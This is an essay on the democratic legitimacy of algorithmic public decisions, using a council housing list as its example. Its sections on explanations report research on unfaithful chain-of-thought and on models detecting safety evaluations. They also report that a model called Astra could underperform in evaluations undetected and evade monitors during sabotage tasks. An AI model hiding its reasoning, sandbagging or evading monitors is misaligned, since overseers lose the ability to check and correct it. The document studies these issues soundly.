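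Deciding one person's place on the housing list involves both kinds of question. The system may have expertise on whether a woman's former partner is likely to find her, but not on whether her danger should count for more than a disabled man's third winter in a car. On Peter's view, the council could defer to the system on the likelihood of an attack, but the councillors should set the relative weights themselves, in a way that lets residents hold them to account. Under the motion as drafted, they would accept the system's forecast and its weights together.

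## Opacity as a threat to legitimacy

Residents can hold councillors to account for the weights in the housing system only if they can find out what those weights are. The contractor that built the system may refuse to publish them, or may publish them in a form only a statistician can read. The system may even contain nothing a resident would recognise as a weight. In all these cases the system is opaque, meaning that the people it affects cannot understand the grounds for its recommendations.

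### Secrecy, skill and mismatch

*Legitimacy and automated decisions* (Chomanski 2022) uses the sociologist Jenna Burrell's 2016 distinction between three sources of opacity in algorithms. The first is secrecy, when a company or government hides how an algorithm works. The second is lack of technical skill, since reading and writing code takes specialist training. The third is a mismatch between machine optimisation and human reasoning. A machine-learning system adjusts a very large number of internal values until its outputs fit its training data, and nothing in that process makes the values correspond to ideas such as "violent partner" or "sick child". A council could print every value without even a computer scientist learning why the system ranked a family third.

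A law could remove most secrecy. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool for defendants. Any trained reviewer could assess its ordinary statistical model, but its maker protects the method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS although the court could not verify the method. It required written warnings about the tool's limits and barred judges from letting a score determine a sentence. A statute requiring the company to open the method to reviewers would have dealt with the problem more directly. Legislators may still have reasons to keep some things secret. For example, a tax authority that published exactly what triggers an audit would help people avoid one.

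Lack of skill is harder to fix by law. A law can fund training or an expert for residents to consult, but it can't make people understand statistics. No law can remove the mismatch from a system that has it. A legislature could forbid public bodies to use such systems, but it would then lose whatever accuracy they add.

Rost's longer list of types of opacity, which he offers as hypotheses, includes two that full disclosure would only partly fix. The first comes from volume. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, and its reviewers could examine any one of them, but reviewing them all strains their capacity. The second arises when standards bodies turn words in a law, such as "fairness", into technical specifications. A council might publish all its code, and residents might still not know that somebody had defined "danger" as a police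 call-out within the past ninety days.

### Danaher's argument

Danaher separates opacity from what he calls hiddenness, the worry that systems collect people's data covertly and without their consent. Hiddenness is mainly a matter of privacy. Opacity would remain a problem even if every household on the housing list had gladly handed over its records, because it concerns whether people can take part in the decisions that bind them. His argument runs as follows:

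1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and to comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits people's scope for active participation and comprehension.
3. Therefore, reliance on algocratic systems is a threat to legitimate decision-making procedures.

Danaher draws on theories like Estlund's for the first premise. In these theories, a procedure must be justifiable by reasons that the people under it can grasp, which is closely related to the publicity requirement. He illustrates the second premise with an Amazon warehouse. Warehouses have usually kept similar things together, so anyone who learned the scheme could find an item. Amazon's "chaotic storage" software gives each item a barcode and assigns it to whatever shelf has room, so a kettle may end up beside a novel. The warehouse wastes less and moves its stock faster, but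 a worker can't fill an order unless the software plots her route. She understands the purpose, and even the principle, but no person could keep track of all the barcodes and free shelves. Danaher expects something similar in government, where officials will start with systems they can follow, come to rely on the results, and gradually move to systems that nobody can follow.

The warehouse example illustrates dependence better than illegitimacy. Amazon doesn't owe the worker a justification for where it stores the kettle, and she finds out at once if the software has sent her to the wrong shelf. But a council that ranks a family fortieth owes them a justification, and they can't tell by looking whether the ranking is right.

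Danaher considers whether it would be enough for citizens to know only that a tax-monitoring system picks out the people most likely to be evading tax, much as the workers know roughly how the warehouse operates. He thinks it would not, because a state that respects its citizens as moral equals may not coerce them with only a rough explanation. They must be able to scrutinise and challenge the factors that make the system accurate. He thinks this requires understanding more than the general rationale, but not in extreme detail.

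By that standard, the council could not simply announce that its system finds the households in most danger. It might meet the standard by explaining that the system counts recent threats, police call-outs and young children, and that a threat counts for about twice as much as a call-out. A resident could then raise the problem of women who never call the police, whereas the vaguer announcement would give her nothing to dispute. Danaher does not specify how much detail is enough, and a council and its critics could disagree about that in good faith.

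The second premise is not true of every algorithm. If a council replaced its officers' discretion with a published table of points and had a computer add them up, its decisions would become easier to understand. Danaher accepts that comprehensible systems are possible in principle, but he doubts that governments will adopt them, partly because of secrecy laws, machine learning, and programmers' habit of building new algorithms on top of older ones that other teams wrote. The useful output comes from the whole collection, which would be extremely laborious to take apart. So the premise is a prediction about which systems governments will adopt. It seems a fair prediction wherever they want a system because it outperforms a table of points.

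Danaher also weighs the harm of opacity against other harms. Algorithms may help an understaffed tax office find evasion that its officials would miss. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Danaher does not endorse this argument, because programmers can build bias into a system, but he thinks careful design might reduce that bias. He therefore concludes that algocracy threatens legitimacy, but not that every opaque decision is illegitimate.

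### A consultation by helicopter

Chomanski describes a stricter version of the argument, in which a decision has no legitimacy without comprehensibility and informed participation. He doubts that Danaher fully endorses it, and replaces it with a weaker presumption that their absence is a prima facie reason to think a decision less legitimate. Legitimacy then comes in degrees, as understanding does, and a government that wants to use an opaque system must justify doing so. A council might do this by showing that the system finds many families its officers would have missed. The presumption would entitle the professor to demand such a justification for the motion, but not to rule the motion out.

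Chomanski relaxes the premise but sets a demanding standard for what counts as comprehensible. In his example, the charter of a city called Springfield requires a public consultation before any binding decision. The council advertises the consultation widely and opens it to everyone, but holds it somewhere people can reach only by helicopter. The council can't claim to have honoured the charter. The choice of venue hurts the poor most, but Chomanski thinks it would be wrong even if all residents had the same income, because taking part would still be expensive. Learning to understand algorithms is expensive too, so a government can't call a system comprehensible merely because someone with enough time and money could learn to follow it.

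Most people also have little reason to make the effort to understand these systems. One person's vote rarely changes a policy, so voters can sensibly decide not to study the details. Chomanski cites attempts to involve residents in city planning through mapping software, which failed to increase participation, probably because learning the software took more effort than residents thought it was worth. Few voters expect to deal with a system that estimates the risk of child abuse or helps decide who waits for trial in jail. The people who do deal with such systems often have the least money to spend on understanding them. Families who need emergency housing, almost by definition, have little money for something like a course in statistics.

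But one person can examine the housing system on behalf of a whole neighbourhood. People who can't read statutes rely on solicitors and advice charities, and a tenants' union could likewise hire a statistician. That would solve much of the skill problem, as long as the union can pay her and the residents have some reason to trust her. It would not help with a mismatch, because the statistician wouldn't understand the system either. Chomanski makes the related point that people who are told what would have changed a result need technical knowledge to judge whether that explanation is accurate.

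### Queen Oona and opaque human judges

Opacity is a reason to prefer officials to an algorithm only if the officials are less opaque. Chomanski tests this by imagining a Queen Oona who tries criminal cases. The ideal Oona weighs the evidence carefully, then explains her verdict clearly and accurately. A more realistic Oona is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has unexpectedly lost, and she wants to stay in favour with the nobles. This second Oona has an adviser, the court sage, who looks at the same evidence and says whether she thinks the defendant is guilty and how confident she is, but never explains why. Independent auditors find that Oona's verdicts are more accurate with the sage's advice. Chomanski thinks we should welcome the sage.

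Chomanski then extends the argument from advice to deference by comparing two more cases. In one, Oona's experience gives her a feel for guilt that she can't put into words, and she becomes much more accurate than she was with the sage's advice. In the other, the auditors discover that the sage alone would be more accurate than the two together, so Oona adopts the sage's verdict whenever they disagree. Chomanski stipulates that she is equally accurate in both cases, and that in both she can't explain some of her verdicts. He argues that anyone who accepts her use of a skill she can't put into words should therefore accept her deference.

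The cases differ in a way that he doesn't discuss. When Oona relies on her own feel for guilt, she believes that the people she convicts are guilty. Deferring changes her verdict only where she and the sage disagree, so every defendant it sends to prison stands before a judge who would have acquitted him. If he asks her why he is going to prison, she can only tell him that the sage thinks he did it and is usually right. Somebody who cares only about accuracy won't mind this, but it will matter a good deal to anybody who thinks a court owes a defendant a verdict that the judge herself believes.

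Chomanski's evidence about real judges is harder to answer. He relies on a review by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Ludwig Sporer, who found that judges' stated reasons for their sentences do not reliably indicate what influenced them. In one study of bail decisions, judges mentioned a complex set of considerations, always including the defendant's ties to the community, but the prosecutor's recommendation predicted their decisions. Researchers later found the same in another setting. On this evidence, people who reject algorithms as opaque may be comparing a real machine with an ideal judge. Chomanski suggests that real voters may have little to lose from algocracy, since they are already largely ignorant of how governments reach decisions.

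Stated reasons can be useful, though, even when they do not describe what went on in the judge's mind. Suppose a judge says bail is refused because the defendant has no ties to the area, when he has a wife and a job there. His lawyer can show that the reason is false, and a higher court can reverse the decision on that ground. Not knowing the rules is also different from being unable to find them out. Most residents have never read the council's housing policy, but one whose application fails can read it. If the policy is contained in a model's internal values, which she could not understand, she has lost that option, even if she had never used it.

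These replies leave much of Chomanski's comparison unrefuted. To defend its officers' discretion, a council would have to check, rather than assume, that the reasons in their files are the real ones.

### Who owes the explanation?

Volkov argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of obligations towards the public and of the public's rights. For instance, a minister who conceals the grounds of a decision may breach a duty to give reasons and make a right of appeal useless. Volkov adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these constraints in the relevant sense. If that is right, the standards of legitimacy that philosophers developed for human government apply less strongly to algorithms, and critics will need a new basis for calling algocracy illegitimate.

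Danaher could agree that it would be odd to accuse the housing software of neglecting its duties and still keep his conclusion, because the duty to explain belongs to the council. A council that owes a family an explanation still owes it after buying a system that can't supply one, just as a landlord must still heat a flat after installing a faulty boiler. Danaher's appeal to moral equality concerns what a state must do before it coerces people, and the state is still coercing them when it uses software. He also warns that even the designers of such systems may not understand them. That would hardly excuse the council, since it chose to use a system it couldn't explain.

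Volkov's argument has more force against a system that ruled with no person or body responsible for it, since it would be unclear who had failed in their duty. The housing motion doesn't create such a system. The argument is still useful against a lazy version of the professor's complaint, because to answer it she must name the right that opacity violates. A family's right to challenge its place on the list is a good candidate.

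### When the system gives reasons

Danaher wrote before officials could ask a system to explain its output. A council could now give each family's file to a large language model and request a ranking with a paragraph of reasons. The paragraph might well be clearer than an overworked officer's note, and a resident could read it without knowing any code. It would also seem to give the resident factors to dispute, which is what Danaher asked for.

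But those factors help her scrutinise the ranking only if they produced it. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in the process guarantees that the explanation matches what caused the output. Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful when it does match. Much of their work concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

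A common test uses a planted hint. In the version described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), researchers record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. They then repeat the question, preceded by a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different, randomly chosen option. They examine only the cases in which the model switches to that option. The hint is the likely cause of the switch, although a model whose answers vary between attempts would sometimes switch anyway. Researchers usually then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the professor.

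*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the "thinking" that recent reasoning models produce first with the answer that the user sees. In its keyword analysis, 87.5% of the thinking acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. In the housing case, a senior officer might have written "near the top, I'd say" on a family's file. The model's thinking could mention that note while the letter to the family cited only the threats against the mother.

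Keyword counts are a crude measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* points out that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer at the end, even though the hint had no influence on its reasoning. The paper also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Similarly, a student who hears that a professor disagrees with her may reread the question, notice a point she had missed, and cite that point instead of the professor. The paper's experiments tested three models on sets of reasoning questions. The models had roughly three to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the results are only indirect evidence about any system a government would buy. Even if the paper is right, a resident would have cause for concern. If a senior officer's note prompted a search for reasons to move a family up, the reasons might all be true,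 but the families below it would still want to know about the note.

In other experiments, described in *Lie to Me* (2026), researchers cut a model's chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the model gives the same answer after its reasoning has been corrupted, the reasoning was probably not producing that answer. The results suggest that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model. The same review reports a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though it used only one type of hint and one set of questions. A council cannot rely on any single percentage from this literature to decide how far to trust the explanations on its own list.

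*Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which concerns whether an observer can learn what she needs to know from the reasoning. A model can describe accurately everything it mentions and still leave out the factor that mattered most. Checking explanations one at a time is unlikely to expose the omission, because a fluent writer could find true facts to support either a high or a low place for almost any family on the list. If neighbourhood actually moves families up or down, every letter can be accurate without revealing that pattern.

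A defender of the system can reply that judges do the same, and the bail study supports her. She can add that models are easier to test. A council can rerun a family's file without the senior officer's note, but nobody can make a judge hear the same bail application again without remembering the first hearing. Such tests are informative only if the model behaves in them as it does in use. Rost cites evidence that recent models can detect safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy and adjust their outputs when they do. He calls this adversarial opacity and thinks disclosure cannot cure it.

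### OpenAI's warning about Astra

AI companies also rely on models' written reasoning, mainly to catch models taking actions that nobody authorised. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's monitorability has decreased relative to that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a stronger phrase from the model card, "a substantial decrease". Astra is better able to control its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

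These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, and a council would have no reason to give such an instruction. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. That is encouraging, but if the flags depend partly on reading the chain of thought, a model whose chain of thought reveals less would receive fewer of them anyway. OpenAI designed, ran and interpreted these tests, so its reassurances call for caution. Its admission that monitoring had become harder is more credible, because the company had little to gain from it.

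Astra does part of its reasoning without words. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, explains the technique, known as recurrent depth or looped Transformers. An ordinary reasoning model writes out each step as text, then uses that text to produce the next. In a looped design, a block of the network feeds its output back into itself several times without producing text. Studies have found that looped models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied to critics that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He thought monitoring could become more difficult, but for reasons unrelated to the architecture. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.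 That would closely resemble the drift Danaher predicted, motivated by savings in computing power.

This weakens one defence of using a model like Astra, that experts at the company can follow its reasoning even if residents can't. It doesn't show that Astra would give a family false reasons for its place on a list. The written reasoning also still has some value. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading it was one of the only ways to piece together how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

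### What interpretability research can show

OpenAI itself concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought. Interpretability researchers try to provide them by directly examining the numbers a model computes internally. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on labeled examples to predict some property of each example from those numbers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes a 2026 study that used probes to identify "Reasoning Theater", in which a model settles on an answer early and then keeps generating reasoning as if the question were still open. Interpretability researchers can therefore sometimes show that the stated reasoning did not produce the answer.

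Showing what did produce an answer is harder. A successful probe shows that some information is present in the model's internal values, but the model may not have used it. To find out, researchers have to change the values and see whether the answer changes too. They also have to choose what to look for. A council that suspects its system of favouring certain neighbourhoods can have someone probe for neighbourhoods, but nobody can probe for an influence they haven't thought of. Rost argues that even an evaluator with full access to a model's weights and training logs may be unable to determine what the model will do once in use.

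Better methods may overcome some of these limits. But Danaher notes that many specialists call a system interpretable if suitably trained peers can interpret it, a standard he considers insufficient for political purposes. Even if researchers could one day fully explain why a model placed one family third, understanding the explanation would probably still take a specialist. The tenants' union's statistician could use it, but the family would have to trust her findings.

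## Publicity and public reason

A council might publish everything about its housing system and still be unable to tell a family why it was ranked ninth. Political theorists call what the family lacks publicity. Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari, who write on machine learning and democracy, treat transparency as access to information about government, which citizens need when they take part in making the law. Publicity is access to the reasons for decisions, which citizens need when officials apply the law to them. According to Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), their test requires an authority to connect an outcome to the relevant facts and the applicable rules in a way that the people affected can follow. A family court can pass this test while sitting in private if it gives the parents full reasons.

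Publicity matters for democracy because officials such as housing officers are unelected, and their decisions have democratic standing only if they carry out what elected bodies have decided. If a housing officer tells a family that the council's policy puts families with children under five first and that their children are older, they can look up the policy, correct the ages or vote against the councillors who wrote it. If she tells them only that they are ranked ninth, they can't check whether she applied the policy correctly.

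### Lazar's argument for a duty to explain

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that a government unable to explain its decisions lacks part of its right to make them. He starts from his three conditions on governing power, and in outline the argument runs:

1. Power over people needs justified aims, but it must also follow proper procedures and belong to people entitled to use it.
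2. Power meets the conditions on procedure and entitlement only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that it does.
3. They can determine this only if those in power can explain how they reach decisions, and who makes them.
4. Therefore, those who govern must be able to explain their decisions to the community, including decisions they make with computational systems.

Step 2, the publicity requirement, is the controversial part. Few people would deny that checking on governments helps to catch abuses. Lazar makes the stronger claim that legitimacy and authority partly consist in the possibility of checking.

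Lazar supports this with an example about litter. A town deputises 1,000 special constables to issue penalties for littering. A computer picks them at random and notifies each one, but keeps no record. The next day a stranger tells a resident to pick up litter that he did not drop. She really is a constable, but nobody, including her, can show it. Lazar doubts that she has given the resident any reason to obey. He thinks the town's attempt to give the constables authority failed because it deputised them in secret.

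Perhaps the constable does have authority, but the resident can't be blamed for ignoring it. Similarly, a plain-clothes police officer who has left her badge at home still seems to have the power of arrest, and someone who walks away from her has an excuse but no right to leave. However, the officer's station can confirm who she is, while nobody will ever be able to do that for the constable. Anyone who thinks this difference matters already accepts much of step 2, which requires only that people be able to check.

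Lazar explains the constables' failure by comparing authorisation with consent. Consent counts for little when a person doesn't know what she is agreeing to. Other people also need to know about it. Otherwise, a neighbour who sees someone driving away in a borrowed car can't tell that the owner lent it. And people can't effectively withdraw permission if they don't know whether it is still in force. A contractor who adjusts the housing system between council meetings is in much the same position as the constables. The councillors authorised some version of the system, but residents can't tell whether the councillors authorised the current one. Lazar therefore wants an audit trail from a decision, through each person who had authority over it, back to the public.

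Lazar also argues from self-determination. He thinks a person who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to prosper is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. He thinks the same of a community whose officials follow models that even AI scientists can't really understand.

The comparison is a little unfair to the housing system, because the astrologer succeeds by luck. Someone who follows an adviser with a long, tested record has a good reason for every choice she makes. But that reason is always the adviser's record, which does not explain what makes one option better than another. If her aims changed, she would not know which of the adviser's recommendations still suited them. A council that came to care more about disabled applicants would have the same difficulty with a list it had never understood.

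Lazar thinks governments owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the people whose cases they decide. Suppose an engineer at the contractor changes the system without permission, and a family comes ninth, where the council's policy would have put it anyway. The family may have no complaint about its place, but every resident can complain that an engineer was making housing policy. On this view the council must be able to explain any decision when asked, but it doesn't have to write an explanation of each one. It can often satisfy the publicity requirement by explaining the system as a whole.

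Explanations of whole systems can reveal serious faults. Lazar's example is Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that sent thousands of notices demanding that people repay benefits. A class action revealed that the scheme averaged people's incomes, a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar's 2024 revision of the paper, which he had presented in 2022, still treats the duty as owed to the whole community. In it, he also asks governments to show that a system's training data are appropriate evidence, that its decisions are robust, and that it makes the right decisions for the right reasons.

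### Reasons that everyone could accept

An explanation can satisfy the publicity requirement and still contain a terrible reason. If a council ranked families on a list by religious devotion and announced this, residents would know how it was governing them. Theorists of public reason also require that the reasons behind a decision be ones that citizens could not reasonably reject. Lazar suggests that perhaps they should be, but he thinks it probably matters more that the reasons are on the record, where people can object to them.

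The modern form of the idea comes from John Rawls. He assumed that people in a free society will always disagree about religion, morality and the good life, and that many of these disagreements are reasonable. If a state justifies its coercion by a doctrine that only some citizens can accept, the others are subject to the will of those who believe it. Rawls's principle of legitimacy therefore appeals to "principles and ideals acceptable to their common human reason" (quoted in Brinkmann 2023, *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*). Equal liberty and equality of opportunity are the usual examples of such principles. Estlund's acceptability requirement, from the argument about epistocracy, is similar.

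Binns (2017) applies public reason to algorithms in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*. He takes accountability to mean that a decision-maker must justify its conduct to someone, and may face a sanction if that person finds the justification inadequate. This definition doesn't settle whose standards the justification must meet. Accountability becomes a formality if the operator's standards prevail, but if those of the person affected prevail, anyone with sufficiently unusual beliefs can object to even the most accurate and responsible system. Binns proposes that the operator should have to justify the system by standards that all reasonable people could accept.

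The proposal also limits what those affected can complain about. In one of Binns's examples, landlords have long favoured tenants of a certain religion, and the designers of a tenant-scoring system remove that bias from its training data. A man who benefited from the bias now has trouble finding a flat. He can't object to losing this advantage, because his religion was never a reason everyone could accept for giving him a home.

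Rawls was concerned mainly with constitutional essentials, and a place on a housing list isn't one. Public reason might also seem unnecessary once a legislature has banned discrimination and set the priorities for housing. Binns replies that legislators can't foresee everything an algorithm will do, and that having to account for a system forces its operators to spell out its goals and limits. The reply seems right for the council, since a vote to house "those in most danger" leaves somebody else to decide what counts as danger.

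### A correlation no official could defend

Public reason covers facts as well as values. Rawls allowed appeals to "plain truths", which citizens generally accept or can find out. Many patterns that machine learning finds are true but not plain in this sense. Binns mentions online lenders who judge borrowers partly by how fast they scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters correctly.

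Suppose the housing system has found a similar pattern in 1,000 past applications. Of the 200 people who typed the form without capital letters, 60 (30%) were in immediate danger, compared with 80 (10%) of the 800 who used capitals. Two mothers now apply for the last room, and their cases are the same in every respect that the council's policy mentions. One typed without capitals, so the system ranks her higher. If the other asks why she didn't get the room, the council would have to tell her, to be truthful, that it was because she used capital letters.

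No official could offer that as a reason, although it is true and the pattern may well hold next year. The policy gives rooms to people in danger, and neither the mother nor the official can see what her typing has to do with danger. The rule also works against many of the people it is supposed to find, since 80 of the 140 applicants in danger used capitals. It would stop working if it became known, because everyone would stop using capitals.

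Now suppose somebody investigates and finds that phones usually add capitals automatically, while the computers in the public library don't. Some women were using the library because a violent partner read their phones. "He reads her phone" is a reason any official could give and any resident could understand. The officer can ask both mothers about it, and the one who used capitals may have borrowed her sister's phone because her own wasn't safe. The correlation was a useful clue, but it became a public reason only after people found out what explained it.

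A fact need not be a cause to serve as a public reason. A better test is whether citizens can see how the fact bears on the question the policy is meant to answer, and could accept its use for that purpose. Binns discusses a European Union court decision about the correlation between being a woman and driving responsibly. Being a woman is not the "real cause" of careful driving, which might be some disposition more common among women, so a causal test would give insurers weaker grounds for using a driver's sex. But a bruise doesn't cause the next assault either, and few people would object to an officer who took it into account. Some causes, such as a person's faith, may also be unacceptable grounds for a decision.

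The council could give a more general reason, that it follows the system because tests show that it finds more families in danger, whatever patterns it uses. Residents can understand this, and Binns agrees that a system's goals sometimes matter more than the way it reaches a particular output. This reason supports having a system, but it would equally support ranking people by religion if that improved the predictions. To rule that out, the council must say which facts it will not use, however well they predict, and must have some way of knowing which facts the system uses. Binns adds that when an operator can say only that a neural network produced the result, people may decide that the justification fails by default.

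### Justifications written afterwards

In a slightly different case, the mother who got the room also has the younger child, but the system still preferred her because of her typing. An officer writing to the other mother looks through both files, notices the younger child's age and gives that as the reason, since the policy favours young children. Everything in the letter is true, and everyone could accept the stated reason.

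On Lazar's reading of Rawls, the state has to show only that its decisions are justifiable, and the letter does that. Lazar himself calls this a mere justification. The letter shows that the decision was acceptable, but not how the council reached it or whether the right people made it. Lazar adds that people may need explanations most when a decision was unjustified, which is when an honest official has no justification to offer. As with a language model's explanations, other true facts, such as how long each mother had waited, might have supported the opposite decision.

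A reason that an official finds after the system has made its recommendation can still be the real reason for the decision, if she is willing to change the result when she can't find one. The council could look for signs of this. If an officer has written 200 letters and always found an acceptable reason for the system's order, the system may be very good, but more probably writing the letters has no effect on the order. If she has moved fifteen families because she could find no acceptable reason for their places, writing the letters has affected the order. She would then be making the decisions herself, with the system's help, and would need more than ten minutes for each file.

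Lazar supports this in his reply to doubts like Chomanski's about people's accounts of their own decisions. He says an institution can explain its decisions without anyone looking into an official's mind, by showing what procedure she followed, what evidence she used, what rationale she presented and whether she treated like cases alike. The officer who moved fifteen families has a record of this kind.

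The council could also have the AI write the letters. As the research on faithfulness showed, the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer, so its letter has the same defect as the officer's first one. A model that only drafts letters also can't correct that defect, because it can't move a family up the list. An officer who signs the letter makes its reasons her own only if she would have refused to sign a bad letter.

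Where nobody can explain each output, Abiri recommends other measures as substitutes. An authority can publish stable principles on what the system is for and what it will not do. When a decision has serious consequences, it can send a short, plain-language letter giving reasons and offer a predictable way to have the decision reconsidered. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in Weber's sense of public acceptance, and these measures seem well suited to producing it. But a clear, courteous letter might produce acceptance even if it is inaccurate. For Lazar's purposes, the published principles must be specific enough that someone can test the system against them.

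### What officials learn from one another

Better explanations might not restore everything the council loses by following the system. Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that machine learning would weaken the public character of administrative decisions even if engineers overcame bias and opacity. She describes public administrations as communities of practice, in which officials talk with one another and with elected representatives, criticise each other's judgements and draw on unwritten practical knowledge. This lets them keep track of what a varied public takes its interests to be. Frost thinks this gives unelected officials some democratic legitimacy, because it helps protect people from domination by the bureaucracy.

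A housing officer might mention over lunch that women on one estate answer "no" to the question about violence because their husbands open the post. Her colleagues then start to read that answer differently. A councillor hears complaints that single men sleeping in cars never get a room, asks the officers why, and raises it at the next meeting. A model trained on last year's files has only the answers on the forms and takes no part in either conversation. Frost claims that the knowledge and logic of such models are largely incompatible with the exchanges that keep these communities going.

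Frost thinks this impoverishment is inevitable wherever public decisions incorporate machine learning, which seems too strong. Officers could meet each week to argue about the system's oddest recommendations, and might talk more about their cases than they did before. Colleagues can also pass on prejudices over lunch. Frost claims only that these communities potentially track the interests of the whole public, and a team that regards single men as troublemakers is not doing so. Her argument applies most clearly to the motion before the council, under which lists would take effect without officers or members having to discuss them.

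### Legitimacy that nobody can detect

Brinkmann challenges the assumption behind step 2. He argues that a government can be legitimate or illegitimate even when observers with average mental capacities are in no position to know it. His main argument is that extreme injustice makes a scheme of power illegitimate and is sometimes undetectable, so illegitimacy is sometimes undetectable too.

Brinkmann illustrates hidden injustice with Smith, a talented working-class student of colour at an elite college. Smith's tutors are a little harsher with him than with others and help him less, and his classmates belittle him. His work suffers and he drops out. The dean sees this treatment as only tough love and banter, and everyone, including Smith, concludes that he lacked talent. Brinkmann adds that many past societies rested on slavery, colonial exploitation or other deep injustices that some of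 their members could not recognise.

Lazar could accept this conclusion. He holds that legitimate power must be recognisable as legitimate, which doesn't imply that people can always recognise illegitimate power. But Brinkmann's argument indirectly raises a problem for his view. Students at a college that treats everyone fairly could know that it does only by ruling out the kind of injustice that Smith suffered, and they may have no feasible way to do so. Either the college is illegitimate, which seems harsh, or it is legitimate although nobody can tell. Lazar leans towards the first answer, since he writes that people who can't tell whether they are being treated as equals are not being treated as equals.

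Lazar can avoid part of the problem, because he applies the publicity requirement to procedures and entitlement, not to every question of justice. Brinkmann's notion of legitimacy is broader, since he holds that any extreme injustice defeats legitimacy unless the injustice is needed to avoid a greater evil. But Lazar's own procedural standards include treating like cases alike, and the college violated that standard without anyone noticing. His restriction to "reasonably competent" citizens doesn't remove the difficulty either, since the dean is reasonable in any ordinary sense.

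Brinkmann's argument supports the council less than it supports the critics of step 2. The ignorance in most of his cases comes from prejudice, ideology or the difficulty of tracing old injustices, and no government could remove it by changing software. Residents can't follow the housing list, however, because the council chose a system that nobody can follow. Brinkmann also describes a case in which the government does cause the ignorance. It conscripts a man named Anthony to fight in a just war but keeps secret the reasons that make the war just. Brinkmann grants that forcing Anthony to fight seems at least morally troubling.

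### When good results outweigh missing reasons

Brinkmann points out that if legitimacy need not be detectable, instrumentalists no longer have to answer an important objection to their view. They can then argue that a system's results make up for its failure to give reasons. Patients would generally choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain. Families in danger might make the same choice about the housing list.

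Lazar objects that the argument would also excuse a wise and benevolent dictator. This won't persuade an instrumentalist who is willing to excuse the dictator. His explanation of why the medical case seems so clear is more useful. Researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients have good grounds for trusting their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. He thinks that governments' use of computational systems often lacks all three.

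The council can't easily verify the housing system's forecasts, and its interests diverge from the families' if a lower estimate of danger saves it money. A system that forecasts floods for the same council does much better on both counts, since anyone can see whether the river rose and nobody at the town hall gains from a wrong forecast. Residents would have little reason to reject its warnings merely because no one could explain how it produced them.

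Lazar gives some weight to results even where these features are missing. His conclusion does not apply to power that is necessary to achieve "some extremely valuable goal", and he accepts that legitimacy comes in degrees. Saving families from violence is plausibly such a goal. But the council would have to show that the opaque system was necessary for it, and that a system its officers could explain would not have found nearly as many of the same families.

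Secrecy can also have good results, as when a tax authority hides what triggers an audit. Lazar accepts that this sometimes overrides the demand for openness, but he argues that a government can still explain itself in private to the public's representatives, as armed forces should when they use AI against an enemy. A committee of councillors could likewise examine the housing criteria in private, so that applicants could not use them to cheat. But even after reading the rule about capital letters, the councillors could not defend it any more than the officer could.

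### Different decisions, different demands

Erman (2025), in *Automated Public Decision-Making and Democratic Legitimacy*, argues that what legitimacy requires varies with the context and complexity of a decision. For routine, low-stakes work such as processing standard applications, software that follows written rules may be enough, as long as it is transparent and someone is accountable for it. Decisions that involve value judgements, context-dependent trade-offs or large effects on society may need more deliberation and public involvement. Erman holds that governments cannot fully delegate these decisions to machine learning without losing democratic legitimacy.

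She also points out that a few multinational companies will probably develop most of the systems that public bodies use. A product designed for many countries may not suit the law and people of a particular town. The council's policy might give priority to families fleeing violence, while the system the council buys treats them as one risk group among many. Publishing the system's reasons would then reveal a policy that nobody in the town had chosen.

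Erman's distinction seems right, but officials could misuse it by classifying a decision as routine because the rule behind it is simple. Robodebt averaged people's incomes, which takes only addition and division, and it sent demands for money to people who could least afford a mistaken bill. The housing office could safely let software check whether a form has a signature. But if the software also rejected every unsigned form, a frightened applicant could be refused a room that night over a missing signature.

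## What kind of explanation citizens need

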